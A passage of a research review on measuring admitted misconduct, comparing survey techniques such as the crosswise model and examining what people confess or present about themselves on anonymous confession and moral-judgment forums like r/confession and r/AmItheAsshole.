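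### The more-is-better assumption

Researchers have usually judged these methods by comparing them with a direct question. They rely on the more-is-better assumption, which holds that if people tend to hide misconduct, the method with the highest estimate gets the most people to tell the truth.

By this standard, the crosswise model does well. Hoffmann, Meisters and Musch (2021), in *Nothing but the truth?*, cite a meta-analysis of 45 studies in its favour and a study in which it recovered a rate the researchers already knew. In their own experiment, they asked 1,946 German students whether they had crossed the road on a "Don't Walk" signal in plain sight of children. They told about half the students to answer honestly and the rest to make a good impression. The instruction to make a good impression sharply lowered the estimate from direct questioning but left the crosswise estimate unchanged.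 This suggests that answers under the crosswise model are hard to fake. However, random answers would also be unaffected by the instruction, so the result doesn't show that the crosswise answers were true.

*Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research* (Höglinger and Diekmann, 2017) tested the assumption by asking about things almost nobody has experienced. The survey asked 1,685 members of a German online panel whether they had ever received a donated organ or had Chagas disease, a parasitic infection found mainly in Latin America. When asked directly, none of 548 people reported a transplant and two of 547 reported Chagas disease. The crosswise estimates were 8% for transplants and 5% for Chagas disease.

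The crosswise model's estimate of excessive drinking was also 12 percentage points higher than the estimate from direct questioning. Without the transplant and Chagas questions, the higher estimate would have looked like another success for the method.

Wolter and Diekmann, in *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, repeated the test with 2,607 German students and 3,203 members of a Swiss online panel, and added a question about dengue fever. The crosswise estimates ranged from 5.2% to 14.7% and were 10.7% overall. They found two main causes. One was that some people rushed, with 67% of the crosswise group in the Swiss panel spending less than 90 seconds on its six questions. The other was that the assumed answer rates for the harmless questions were sometimes wrong. The researchers had assumed that 84.5% of mothers' house numbers would begin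 with a digit from 1 to 6, but only 65% of the Swiss respondents said so when asked directly. When the researchers used the measured rates, the students' false admissions fell and were no longer significantly different from zero. The Swiss respondents' false admissions also fell, but did not disappear.

Direct questions also produced false admissions. In the Swiss panel, between 1.8% and 3% of people claimed each of the three conditions when asked directly. These figures roughly halved when the researchers left out people who finished the survey in less than seven minutes, so many of the claims were probably careless clicks.

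Wolter and Diekmann also tried the item count technique, in which people report only how many items on a list apply to them. One group gets a list of harmless items, and another gets the same list plus the sensitive item. The difference between the groups' averages gives the share of people to whom the sensitive item applies. The technique produced no significant false positives in five of six tests. It did worse in a study by Kuhn and Vivyan that compared answers with official voting records. There, it did not get more non-voters to admit that they hadn't voted, and it made more voters appear not to have voted.

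### When researchers know who cheated

Questions about rare diseases can reveal false admissions but not false denials. To measure both, Höglinger and Jann gave people a chance to cheat and then asked whether they had. They recruited 6,505 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay, and analysed the answers of 6,152. Each person played one of two dice games for a $2 bonus.

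In the prediction game, players privately guessed the result of a roll, then reported whether they had been right. One player in six should win by luck, so the researchers could use the excess of claimed wins to estimate how many players had cheated, but couldn't tell which ones. In the other game, players had to roll a six on an online die, and the software recorded the result. Players weren't told about the recording but could easily guess that it was possible. About 25% cheated in the prediction game and 5% in the recorded one.

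When asked directly, only 10% of the cheaters in the prediction game admitted it, compared with about 70% in the recorded game, where somebody could have checked. The possibility of being checked may not explain the whole difference, because the few people who cheated in the recorded game might have been less embarrassed about it. But the result runs against the idea that more privacy always brings more honesty. Höglinger and Jann suggest that people can also use methods designed for safe confession to lie safely.

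With the crosswise model, 28% of the cheaters in the prediction game admitted it, nearly three times the share who did when asked directly. The model also counted 10.7% of the honest players as cheaters. If 250 of 1,000 players cheated, these rates would give about 70 true admissions and 80 false ones. The resulting estimate of 15% is closer to the true 25% than the direct question's estimate, which was under 5%, but more than half of the admissions behind the 15% are false.

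In the recorded game, false admissions distorted the total more because there were fewer real cheaters. The crosswise model wrongly counted 11.9% of honest players as cheaters, or about 113 people in a group of 1,000 with 50 actual cheaters. The direct question gave an accurate total of about 5%.

Hoffmann and colleagues accept that the crosswise model can produce false positives, but argue that its estimates are usually closer to the truth than those from direct questions. The prediction game supports this for misconduct that is fairly common and that people usually deny. But their argument is about totals, and a method that adds more false admissions than true ones is worse for someone who wants to know whether a particular admission is true.

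Höglinger and Jann also tested forced response and a method in which chance decides whether people answer the sensitive question or a harmless one. Both produced few false admissions, but neither got significantly more cheaters to confess than the direct question did.

### People already caught for fraud

The dice games involved a $2 bonus. Van der Heijden and colleagues studied more serious misconduct by interviewing people in three Dutch cities whom the authorities had already caught committing benefit fraud. The interviewers didn't know this, and the respondents didn't know that the researchers would find out. The interviewers avoided the word "fraud" and asked whether respondents had ever failed to declare part of their income to the social security department.

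Only 25% of those asked directly said yes. The share was 19% among those who typed their answers into a computer the interviewer couldn't see, but the groups were small and the difference wasn't significant. Many respondents had little schooling, and 22% of those assigned to the computer had to switch to the direct question. Forced response raised admissions to 43%, and Kuk's cards to 49%.

Some of the people who said no may not have thought they had done anything wrong. The department counted reporting a new job late as fraud, for example. Others may have been afraid of the consequences, even though their cases were closed. People who were still unemployed and receiving benefits were less willing to admit to anything.

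Everyone in the study was guilty, so it couldn't detect false admissions, which makes the higher figures difficult to interpret. If every respondent had answered at random, the formulas would have produced estimates of 44% for forced response and 50% for the cards, almost exactly what the researchers found. The match could be a coincidence. In a separate survey of the Dutch public, the card method gave sensible results for questions that people had no reason to lie about, such as car ownership, which it estimated at 68%, compared with 67% from direct questions. But those respondents were a cross-section of the public, while around a fifth of those who used the cards in the fraud study found them hard to understand. Random answers may therefore account for some of the improvement.

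The table brings together the error rates from these tests. A dash means that the study could not measure the rate.

| Test | Method | Guilty people who denied it | Innocent people counted as admitting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction game | Direct question | 90% | About 0 |
| Prediction game | Crosswise model | 72% | 10.7% |
| Recorded dice game | Direct question | About 30% | About 0 |
| Recorded dice game | Crosswise model | No significant improvement | 11.9% |
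| Transplants and Chagas disease, German panel | Direct question | – | 0 to 0.4% |
| Transplants and Chagas disease, German panel | Crosswise model | – | 5% to 8% |
| Transplants and two diseases, Swiss panel | Direct question | – | 1.8% to 3% |
| Transplants and two diseases, students and Swiss panel | Crosswise model | – | 5.2% to 14.7% |
| Benefit fraud | Direct question | 75% | – |
| Benefit fraud | Typed into a computer | 81% | – |
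| Benefit fraud | Forced response | 57% | – |
| Benefit fraud | Kuk's cards | 51% | – |

Denial rates vary widely, and not only because survey methods differ. Van der Heijden and colleagues mention earlier Dutch studies in which about 90% of people caught evading vehicle tax denied it when asked by telephone, while teenagers reported 60 to 70% of the offences for which the police had ever caught them. With this much variation, no single correction could turn survey admissions into a true figure for misconduct.

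### From survey answers to forum posts

People who post on a confession board are in much the same position as those who texted an automated system in the smartphone experiment, so the experiment gives some reason to expect them to be franker than people in an interview. It is less useful for comparing forum posts with web surveys, which already offer most of the same privacy.

The bigger difference is that researchers ask survey respondents a question, while forum posters choose to write. A forum has no record of the people who would have said no. Researchers who ask 1,000 people the same question record both "yes" and "no" answers, so they can calculate a rate and, with good records, correct it.

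False admissions also have different causes in surveys and on forums. Wolter and Diekmann thought it unrealistic that up to 15% of people would deliberately claim a disease they had never had, and blamed rushing and faulty questions instead. Those mistakes wouldn't produce a long, detailed confession on a forum. If one is false, the writer is more likely to have invented the story or exaggerated a true one. Researchers therefore can't use the survey error rates to estimate the share of forum posts that are false, which could be much lower or much higher.

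In both surveys and forums, a few false admissions distort the record of rare acts more than that of common ones. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 employees have claimed for a trip they never took, and all 10 admit it in a survey. If 2% of the other 990 tick the wrong box, they add about 20 false admissions, and two thirds of the total are false. If 300 of the 1,000 had padded a taxi fare and all admitted it, the same error rate among the other 700 would add only 14 false admissions to 300 true ones. On a forum, a few made-up confessions would likewise most distort the record of rare and spectacular fraud, which is also the kind people have most reason to make up.

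## What people confess on anonymous boards

People on confession boards admit to petty theft and slacking at work, but they also write about sex, loneliness and their private thoughts, and complain about other people. No study has counted how many posts describe ordinary rule-bending, so its share can only be inferred from research designed to measure something else.

### Topics on r/confession

*Dumping the Closet Skeletons Online* (Yang and Huang, 2019) is the most detailed study of a single board. It covers r/confession, which is separate from r/confessions and has had stricter rules. Yang and Huang collected 17,563 posts and 212,405 comments from April to October 2018.

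Yang and Huang first ran the submissions through a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same posts. Researchers then name each group. Yang and Huang settled on 27 topics, mainly recreation, Reddit itself, food, sexuality and race. They concluded that topics related to sex and recreation were the most common, but that the board as a whole resembled "an encyclopedia of life".

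Posts on the same topic can describe very different conduct. Someone who steals a colleague's lunch, someone who binges in secret, and the employee who claimed $80 for a $62 client dinner might all use words about food. The model therefore shows what people were writing about, but not whether they had broken a rule.

### Acts, thoughts and excuses

Yang and Huang read a random sample of 800 submissions and 600 comments and labelled what they found. After five rounds they had 71 labels and an inter-rater reliability of 83%.

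The researchers divided the confessions into two kinds. The first covers experiences and conditions, usually told as stories with a plot. These include antisocial or illegal behaviour and deception, but also traumatic histories, embarrassing experiences and addictions. The second covers "innermost thoughts", such as unacceptable ideas, odd desires, fears and hidden secrets. These posts were more fragmentary and usually weren't about anything the writer had done.

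Yang and Huang didn't report how many of the 800 submissions fell into each category. Thoughts were common enough to form one of the two main categories, but their share could have been a tenth or a half. The posts about experiences aren't all admissions of wrongdoing either, since someone who describes a traumatic childhood hasn't broken a rule.

Most confessors wanted to vent, and many said so. Some had nobody to talk to or were afraid to seek help in person. Others were following up on their own earlier post or responding to one that reminded them of something in their own lives. These responses could distort the mix of acts on the board. If a confession about stealing office supplies becomes popular, a dozen readers might add their own, and office theft would seem to have become more common when people were only posting about it more often.

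Yang and Huang found that confessors also tried to protect themselves by making excuses, looking for other people like themselves, using throwaway accounts, offering to delete the post if necessary, and leaving out details that might cause trouble offline. The one excuse they quote concerns the risk of posting. The writer guessed that the post was "too generic for anyone to read and care about". The researchers' label for excuses therefore seems to mix reassurance about being caught with justification of the act. Their findings fit the prediction that anonymous posters still make excuses, but Yang and Huang had no signed confessions for comparison, so they can't show whether anonymity makes excuses rarer.

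### Confessors and throwaway accounts

*Investigating Reddit Self-Disclosure and Confessions* (Miller, 2020) surveyed 628 Reddit users recruited through advertisements and posts on the site. About three quarters read confession subreddits at least occasionally, but only 141 (22.5%) had ever posted on one. More (41.1%) had posted something somewhere on Reddit that most or all of their friends and family didn't know, so many private disclosures probably appear outside confession forums.

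People who had shared such information were somewhat lonelier than the rest, averaging 3.01 against 2.58 on a five-point scale. They also reported slightly less support from others and a slightly greater taste for risk and novelty. Among all users, those who posted more often on confession subreddits felt less connected to other people, but how often users posted, read and responded to confessions together explained only about 2% of the variation in connectedness. Loneliness may lead people to post, or time spent on Reddit may make them lonelier. In either case, someone who can joke with a friend about padding expenses has less need of a confession board.

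Of the 141 confessors, 27.0% had always used a throwaway account, 44.7% had used both a throwaway and their regular account, and 28.4% had always used their regular account. A regular account can reveal personal details about the person confessing. HuffPost reported that a Reddit user, apparently posting from his usual account, wrote that he had killed his sister's abusive boyfriend and that the death had been ruled an overdose. Readers soon said they had found many personal details about him, and he tried to take the confession back. Neither the original post nor the retraction is good evidence of what happened, because he had a strong reason to retract the confession whether or not it was true.

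The best evidence on how throwaway posts differ from others comes from mental-health forums. Pavalanathan and De Choudhury (2015), in *Identity Management and Mental Health Discourse in Social Media*, collected 32,509 posts from mental-health subreddits and 21,842 from subreddits on other subjects. They identified throwaways by their usernames or by posts that mentioned using one. Throwaways wrote 7.85% of the mental-health posts and 1.37% of the others, so people used them nearly six times as often when the subject carried a stigma. Both figures are probably too low, since this method missed throwaways with ordinary names unless their owners mentioned them. The figures count posts, so they aren't comparable with Miller's, which count people who had ever used a throwaway.

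Within the mental-health forums, throwaway posts differed from those by regular accounts in several ways:

- They were about 31% longer.
- "I", "me" and similar words made up 11.8% of the text, compared with 11.2%.
- They referred more often to family and to third parties, and addressed readers as "you" less often.
- They contained more negations, such as "not" and "never".
- The replies they received were typically longer too.

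Most of the differences in wording were small. Pavalanathan and De Choudhury also describe throwaway posts as more negative and less inhibited, based partly on common phrases. Those from throwaway accounts included statements of self-hatred and of wanting to die, while those from regular accounts more often asked for help. But the paper doesn't list words for negative emotions among the significant differences between the two kinds of account. The large gap in negative emotion was between throwaway posts about mental health and those about other things, and the subject probably explains much of it.

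They don't claim that throwaway accounts cause people to write differently. People with more painful stories may be more likely to create one. Nobody has made the same comparison on a confession board, where a throwaway confession of expense padding might also be longer and more personal.

### Confessing to feel less guilty

If people confess because they feel guilty, they should value replies that make them feel better. Levontin and Yom-Tov (2017), in *Negative Self-Disclosure on the Web*, tested this on Yahoo Answers, a site where people asked strangers questions. They found 984 questions containing "guilt" or "guilty". Independent judges picked out the 437 in which the writer felt personally guilty, which had received 2,587 answers.

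The researchers randomly sampled 448 answers to 267 of these questions. Five judges rated each answer from 1 to 7 for how well it would relieve the asker's guilt, and the average was the answer's guilt-relief score. One pregnant woman felt guilty about drinking two or three green tea Frappuccinos a week. A reply saying this shouldn't do the baby much harm scored 5.4, while one from a former Starbucks worker who called the drinks very bad for her scored 2.8.

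Askers on the site can mark one reply as the best answer, and they had chosen 55 of the 448 answers (12.3%). With each extra point of guilt relief, an answer's odds of being chosen rose 60%. For an answer with an average chance, that would be a rise from about 12% to about 18%.

Levontin and Yom-Tov checked whether answers that relieved guilt were simply better answers. They found that the guilt-relief score didn't predict which answers other users had voted best. This supports their explanation, but only weakly, because 65% of the answers had received no positive votes.

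The researchers also expected that people who felt relieved of guilt would feel less need to make up for what they had done. They measured helpfulness by how long each person took to answer someone else's question after receiving a reply. Each extra point of guilt relief was associated with a rate of helping others that was about 11% lower. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and it missed the usual threshold (p = 0.077) when the analysis did not account for whether the person had chosen the reply as the best answer. People who received comforting replies may also have done less serious things and so had less to make up for.

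The link between relief and the choice of best answer is firmer, and it implies that confessors have a motive to describe their acts in a way that strangers will forgive. They could do this without saying anything false. Levontin and Yom-Tov cite an earlier study in which some participants admitted to only part of their unethical behaviour. An employee who has padded the expense claim for every client dinner for two years might confess to padding one and accept comfort for that.

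Searching for the word "guilt" also affected which acts the researchers found. Their examples concern a pregnant woman's coffee and a dieter who ate four chocolate biscuits, and neither person broke anyone else's rule. People can feel guilty about harmless conduct and feel no guilt about cheating their employer, so searching for "guilt" is a poor way to find rule-bending.

### Confessing to amuse or to bond

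Some boards have little to do with guilt. The @fesshole account on X, formerly Twitter, asks its followers to send in confessions. Ross and Bhatia (2025), in *@Fesshole and the discourse of confession on X*, analysed a collection of these posts and concluded that "confessors seek to bond in place of absolution". The posts range from trivial to serious and give readers something to recognise in themselves. Ross and Bhatia examine how the posts affect an audience and do not count the acts confessed.

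Readers who want to recognise themselves in confessions may encourage people to post about common misdeeds. A confession about rounding up a taxi fare would suit @fesshole better than one about embezzling a pension fund, because more readers have done it. The mix of misdeeds could then be more realistic, as on a loophole forum, even if the individual accounts are less truthful.

Users of one college board doubted what they read there. In 2008 students at Amherst College in Massachusetts could post on the Amherst Confessional, a website that asked for no name or pseudonym. State (2008), in *Anonymity and Acrimony on an Internet Forum*, invited 432 students, a random quarter of the student body, to take a survey. Of the 318 who began it, 69 had posted on the site. He asked posters how far their posts represented their real problems and opinions, and 26 of the 49 who answered chose "sometimes",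 "in a few cases" or "never". When he asked about other people's posts, 41 of 49 chose one of those answers.

The question covered jokes, arguments and comments as well as confessions, so the answers don't mean that half of the confessions were lies. One student said most of their comments were jokes that exaggerated a real opinion. Among reasons for posting, posters rated replying to offensive statements highest, at 3.15 out of 5. Spilling out problems and opinions scored 2.50, about the same as making fun of other posters.

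In April 2008 the site received 9,533 posts, compared with 1,683 on a campus forum that required students to log in with a college email address. Some of the extra posts came from a scandal about malicious posts and from a spamming campaign by students who disliked the site. A few people probably wrote much of the rest, since only 11 of the students surveyed said they posted more than once a month.

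*Anonymity, Community, and Expression* (2025) found a similar mixture of motives on three Israeli Facebook pages, two for university students and one for soldiers. Coders classified about 1,280 of the posts with the most likes and comments from May and June 2022. They labelled 30.2% as venting, 29.8% as cynical or entertaining, 20% as offering help or community, and 10.6% as criticism. One follower told an interviewer that people write "because they are seeking likes and amusement", while others described the pages as a refuge for people with nowhere else to turn. Because the study selected popular posts, it may overstate how much of the writing is entertaining.

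Anonymous apps have an even looser connection to confession. *Anonymous Hyperlocal Communities* (2022) examined Jodel, an app for anonymous messages to people nearby, in Saudi Arabia. Its users mostly sought information, entertained one another and talked about people and relationships. Entertaining posts got many votes but the fewest replies. *The Many Shades of Anonymity*, by Correa, Silva and colleagues, compared Twitter with Whisper, an app on which people post without a lasting identity. The researchers asked people whether posts ought to be anonymous, and most Whisper posts fell between a clear yes and a clear no. Neither study measured rule-bending, but the second suggests that even an app built for secrets contains many posts that some people would be willing to put their names to.

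### How house rules shape the record

A board's content also depends on what its moderators allow. In *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance*, Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues (2018) studied the rules of 100,000 subreddits and noted that site-wide guidelines and norms may also influence behaviour. r/confession shows how much a subreddit's own rules can matter.

The rules of Reddit's confession subreddit have changed over time. Miller quotes a loose version that defines a confession as a personal fact the writer would prefer to keep hidden, "frequently associated with an admission of a moral or legal wrong". He found that users also posted about personality quirks, sex and feelings. *Reddit Confession Subreddit Submission Rules and Guidelines*, an undated copy by apayan, contains a stricter version. It requires posters to have intentionally done something illegal or immoral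 that others don't know about, and to express regret. It excludes thoughts, dreams, opinions, accidents and other people's misdeeds.

The invented posts below show what the strict version would do to accounts of expense claims.

| Post | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "I've padded every client dinner for two years and I'm ashamed of it." | Yes | Intentional, secret and regretted |
| "I've padded every client dinner for two years. They underpay me." | No | No regret |
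| "I keep thinking about padding my next claim." | No | Only a thought |
| "My manager pads all of his claims." | No | Someone else's act |
| "I claimed the same taxi twice by mistake." | No | An accident |
| "They wanted a receipt for everything, so I sent one for every stick of gum." | No | Neither illegal nor immoral |

The strict rules exclude thoughts and accidents, which makes a post more likely to describe actual misconduct. But they also exclude rule-bending that people think is justified, harmless or funny, which probably includes much of the rule-bending at work. Malicious compliance doesn't qualify for two reasons, because the rule-bender obeyed the instruction and is usually proud of it.

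Writers can also get around the regret rule by adding an insincere apology. Suppose 100 people want to post about padding their expenses, and only 20 regret it. If 10 of the others pretend to, the board will have 30 posts, all of them remorseful. A reader would conclude that people who pad their expenses feel bad about it, when 80 of the 100 don't. Each account of the padding could still be accurate.

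Some posts would fail the regret rule. In a dataset on Hugging Face, a site where developers share data and models, a driver describes leaving room for other cars to merge when a lane is ending, then deliberately closing the gap on anyone who hasn't merged. The driver admits that this isn't the safest practice but thinks latecomers deserve to be stuck. Another dataset on the site pairs the titles of confessions with replies. When one person confessed to stealing from the school store in fourth grade, a commenter replied that they would have done the same. These examples show that confession forums contain both unapologetic rule-bending and approving replies, but not how common either is.

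It isn't clear when r/confession adopted the strict rules or how firmly moderators enforced them. The many posts about thoughts in Yang and Huang's data suggest that in 2018 the rules were looser or that moderators let violations stand. A post could also disappear despite meeting the regret requirement. A third collection, on Hugging Face, includes a 2021 post to r/confession whose title expresses regret over hiring an escort, but whose text has been replaced by the word "removed". Researchers who combine posts from different years, or merge r/confession with the nearly rule-free r/confessions, could mistake differences in moderation for differences in how people behave or feel.

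On Facebook, either a page's administrators or the company can reject a confession. People submit posts to the Israeli pages through a link or a private message, and administrators decide which to publish. *Anonymity, Community, and Expression* describes such screening as including an authenticity check, but administrators have little to check if they don't know who wrote the post.

Facebook's rules can keep confessions of even petty misconduct off a page. According to ANU Observer's *The Benefits and Burdens of Anonymity*, a woman confessed on a page for students at the Australian National University that she had deleted a sports app from her ex-boyfriend's phone in revenge. Facebook gave the page a strike for promoting crime. The moderators, worried about further strikes, began to check each confession against Facebook's guidelines and rejected more confessions. A researcher who saw only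 the published posts would find fewer small acts of revenge and might wrongly infer that students were taking revenge less often.

### How much is ordinary rule-bending

The studies of the college and Facebook pages offer the clearest counts by subject, but they measure different things. State asked people which subjects they had started threads about and let them choose several, while the coders of the Israeli pages reported the share of posts on each subject.

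| Board | Subject | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Amherst Confessional | Love, sex and relationships | 70% of people who started threads |
| Amherst Confessional | Personal and family problems | 37% |
| Amherst Confessional | Individual students and staff | 33% |
| Amherst Confessional | Race, class and sexuality | 30% |
| Amherst Confessional | Campus events and parties | 22% |
| Israeli Facebook pages | Behaviour in formal settings | 27.5% of posts |
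| Israeli Facebook pages | Relationships and sexuality | 18.9% |
| Israeli Facebook pages | Social interactions | 15.5% |

Neither study had a category for wrongdoing, let alone for work, money or small lies. Some rule-bending could fall under the other categories. A soldier who dodged guard duty might come under behaviour in formal settings, but so might one who complained about an officer. A lie to a partner would come under relationships.

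Yang and Huang's labels are closer to the question, since they include deception and antisocial or illegal behaviour. But deception could mean anything from an affair to a false excuse for missing work, and illegal behaviour anything from shoplifting to assault. Without frequencies for each label, they can't show how much of the board was about crime or trauma either.

Miller lists six of r/confession's most popular posts of all time, and one is plainly about bending rules at work: "I do nothing at my new job and nobody has seemed to notice." Two others involve pranks or tricks. One writer fed dog food to a boyfriend and his friend, and another made a fake Facebook account to expose a friend's cheating. The remaining three concern the writer's own infidelity, a report to child protection services and a suicide attempt. Miller chose these as illustrations from posts that readers had voted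 to the top, so they can't be used to estimate how common rule-bending is among confessions.

The evidence suggests that ordinary rule-bending is a regular but minority subject on confession boards, and that sex, relationships and personal distress are more common subjects. The first claim is fairly safe, because petty theft, slacking and deceit appear even in small samples. The second is less certain for r/confession, where strict enforcement of the board's rules would have removed many posts about thoughts and feelings and left a higher proportion of misdeeds.

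A better estimate would take little extra effort. If Yang and Huang had counted the posts about work, money and small lies in their random sample of 800 submissions and found, say, 80, they could have estimated the share at 10%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

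## How posters present themselves on advice and moral-judgment forums

People who post on advice and moral-judgment forums want practical help or a ruling on who was wrong, which is more specific than what people who post confessions want. Most research on these forums examines how readers judge the posts. But the posts are also self-reports, so they record only the rule-bending that posters admit.

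### The verdicts on r/AmItheAsshole

Titles on r/AmItheAsshole begin with "AITA" ("am I the asshole") for something the poster has done, or "WIBTA" ("would I be the asshole") for something they are considering. Commenters can give one of five labels, and the label in the highest-scoring comment becomes the verdict, even if most commenters disagree with it.

For *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021), Botzer, Gu and Weninger collected 7,500 posts from January 2017 to August 2019 and 1,260,818 judgments from the comments.

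| Label | Meaning | Judgments | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTA | Not the asshole | 717,006 | 57% |
| YTA | You're the asshole | 372,850 | 30% |
| NAH | No assholes here | 91,903 | 7% |
| ESH | Everyone sucks here | 79,059 | 6% |

Commenters use the fifth label, INFO, to ask the poster for more information, and Botzer and colleagues left those comments out. Of the remaining judgments, 64% cleared the poster (NTA or NAH).

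Posters may do so well because they behaved well, because they picked disputes in which they had behaved well, or because they told the story to their own advantage, and the counts can't show which. The counts also depend on how researchers choose posts. Botzer and colleagues required at least 50 comments, and *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues, 2022) reports that posts with a YTA verdict attract an average of 108 comments, compared with 79 for those with an NTA verdict. Counting posts instead of comments, Nguyen and colleagues found that 65% received NTA in 2018 and 55% in 2019. They could not recover posts that had disappeared before they collected the data. If people delete their posts after an unfavourable verdict, the surviving posts make posters look better than they did on the forum.

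### Which conflicts people post about

Nguyen and colleagues collected 108,307 posts and sorted most of them into 47 topics. The largest were communication and relationships. Most posts fitted two topics about equally well, so the researchers also counted pairs. The ten most common pairs include communication with money, and time with work. Money and work therefore come up regularly, often in quarrels between people who know each other.

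*A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger collection of 369,161 posts from 2018 to 2021. Of these, 21% concerned family, 8.4% the office and 4.2% weddings.

As on r/confession, a post's topic is little guide to whether anyone bent a rule. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a student who asks about inventing research experience for PhD applications and doubts that universities will check with every professor. The topic model's best matches for the post were education, school, money and mental health, none of which indicates the planned fraud.

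Yudkin and colleagues' classification is more useful here because it describes what people did. The researchers read several hundred posts, drew up a list of 29 types of dilemma and trained a program to find them in the rest. One post can contain several types. The table lists some of the types and, for each, the average share of judgments that blamed the poster, weighted by upvotes.

| Type of dilemma | Share of posts | Judgments blaming the poster |
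|---|---|---|
| Doing something that a friend, partner or relative dislikes | 44.2% | 32.7% |
| Overreacting to someone's behaviour | 35.7% | 38.0% |
| Not doing something that a friend, partner or relative expects | 24.0% | 23.6% |
| Harming or offending someone by accident | 22.9% | 34.7% |
| Passing judgment on someone | 8.7% | 42.7% |
| Deliberate dishonesty | about 2% | 43.2% |
| Cheating where others trust or cooperate with you | about 2% | 45.3% |

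The two figures of about 2% are rough estimates based on the study's margins of error, which shrink with the square root of the number of posts. The margin for cheating is about five times as wide as the margin for the type in the first row, so cheating should appear in roughly 1/25 as many posts. The same calculation gives 8% for passing judgment, close to the reported 8.7%.

None of the 29 types specifically covers breaking a law or an employer's rule. Padding an expense claim could count as cheating, dishonesty or stealing, and jumping a queue as failing to follow a procedure. The cheating category seems to include a good deal of infidelity, since cheating is much more common in posts about boyfriends than about mothers. Dishonest rule-bending at work is therefore probably a small part of the forum.

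That would make sense on a forum for disputes between people. About 80% of the posts mention someone with an identifiable relationship to the poster, such as a sister or a manager. An employee who pads an expense claim cheats a company, so there is no dispute with another person until a colleague finds out.

To check whether Reddit's users were unusual, Yudkin and colleagues asked 510 people, chosen to match the US population, to describe a time they had worried about being in the wrong. Types of dilemma that were common on the forum tended to be common in the survey too (a correlation of 0.73). But there were differences, such as in privacy violations, which appeared in 2.3% of forum posts and more than 10% of survey accounts. People coded the survey accounts and a program coded the posts, which may explain some of the gap.

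This is good evidence that the forum reflects what people worry about, but weaker evidence about what they do, because someone who pads claims without worrying about it would not have mentioned it in either place.

### One act told twice

Suppose that the employee who claimed $80 for a $62 client dinner has been padding claims for two years. A colleague saw the bill and asked about it. On a confession board, the employee might write:

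"Last week I claimed $80 for a client dinner that cost $62. I've been doing this for two years. A colleague saw the bill, so I told her I'd typed it wrong."

On r/AmItheAsshole, the same employee might write:

"AITA for snapping at a colleague over my expenses? I take clients out three evenings a month and don't get paid for my time. Last week I was rushing to send in my claim, and a $62 dinner went down as $80. My colleague brought it up in front of the whole team. I was humiliated and told her to mind her own business. My boyfriend thinks she was out of line."

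| Fact | Confession | Request for judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed $80 for a $62 dinner | Yes | Yes, but it sounds like a slip |
| Had padded claims for two years | Yes | No |
| Told the colleague it was a typing error | Yes | No |
| Snapped at the colleague | No | Yes |
| Works unpaid evenings | No | Yes |

Every sentence of the request could be true, but the employee asks only about the lesser offence, so that readers will argue about manners instead of fraud. A program that sorts dilemmas would probably label the confession as dishonesty and the request as rudeness or overreaction, so a count of dishonest acts would miss the request.

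The request is worse in some ways, but unlike the confession, it mentions the unpaid evenings, which may be part of the reason for the padding.

### The case for and against candour

Requests for judgment are arguably less candid than confessions. People who want a favourable verdict can choose which dispute to post, what to ask about it and which facts to include, and the other party isn't there to object. They also have little reason to ask about an act that is plainly wrong, since they already know the answer. Yudkin and colleagues acknowledge that such acts may be missing from the forum.

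However, people have to state the awkward facts to get usable advice. An employee who asks whether the colleague is likely to report the claim has to mention the padding. The student with the invented research experience put the planned lies in the title of the post. Readers can also ask about anything that seems missing.

However, someone who has already quarrelled with a colleague may only want support, and can get it with half the story.

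### Whether posters choose cases they can win

The verdicts give some support to the idea that posters choose favourable cases. On average, only 31% of judgments in Yudkin and colleagues' data blamed the poster. Most judgments did not blame the poster even when the post involved cheating. Either the cheating was minor, or the posters had described it so that it seemed justified.

Readers were most lenient towards people who had not done something that a friend, partner or relative expected, such as hanging up someone else's washing. Yudkin and colleagues infer that people worry more than they need to about refusing such requests. That may be right, but some posters may have known that readers would side with them and wanted a verdict to show the other person.

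Posts that split readers evenly do not seem to be the norm on the forum. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used 135 of its posts, on subjects from choosing a gift to reporting suspected wrongdoing. Opinion on them ranged from near agreement to an even split, but the researchers had deliberately picked extra posts that divided readers, to have enough of them. That choice and the low average rate of blame both fit a forum where people more often bring disputes they expect to win than ones they find difficult.

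Chen and colleagues also show why a verdict is a poor measure of how much a post admits. They asked 2,159 people to judge two dilemmas each, then showed some of them how Reddit readers' verdicts had split, without telling them anything more about what the poster had done. These people changed their verdict or became less confident in 15.9% of cases, compared with 5.3% in a control group.

### Whether the wording changes the verdict

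Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zhou, Smith and Lee, which found that posters who used the passive voice about themselves were more likely to receive a not-at-fault verdict. A poster might write "I was shouted at" instead of "she shouted at me". If such wording sways verdicts, posters have more reason to slant their stories.

In *Author as Character and Narrator*, Giorgi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) seem to have found that posters whom readers blamed tended to present themselves as lacking control over events and to tell emotional, opinionated stories.

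The two findings may be compatible, since "I was shouted at" describes another person's act and "I had no choice" excuses the writer's own. But neither study shows that the wording changed anyone's mind, because people who really were mistreated have more reason to use the passive. To separate the effect of the wording from that of the conduct, researchers have to change the wording while keeping the facts the same.

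van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, did this with language models as the judges. They took 2,939 posts from early 2025, had one model write 11 altered versions of each, and asked four others to judge them. Some versions changed an irrelevant detail, such as the weather. Some retold the story from a different point of view, and others added a sentence intended to win sympathy or invite blame.

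| Change to the post | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (the models judged the same post again) | 8.3% |
| Irrelevant detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| Added sentence about blame | 10.8% |
| First person, without the forum's own phrases | 21.3% |
| Third person | 27.3% |

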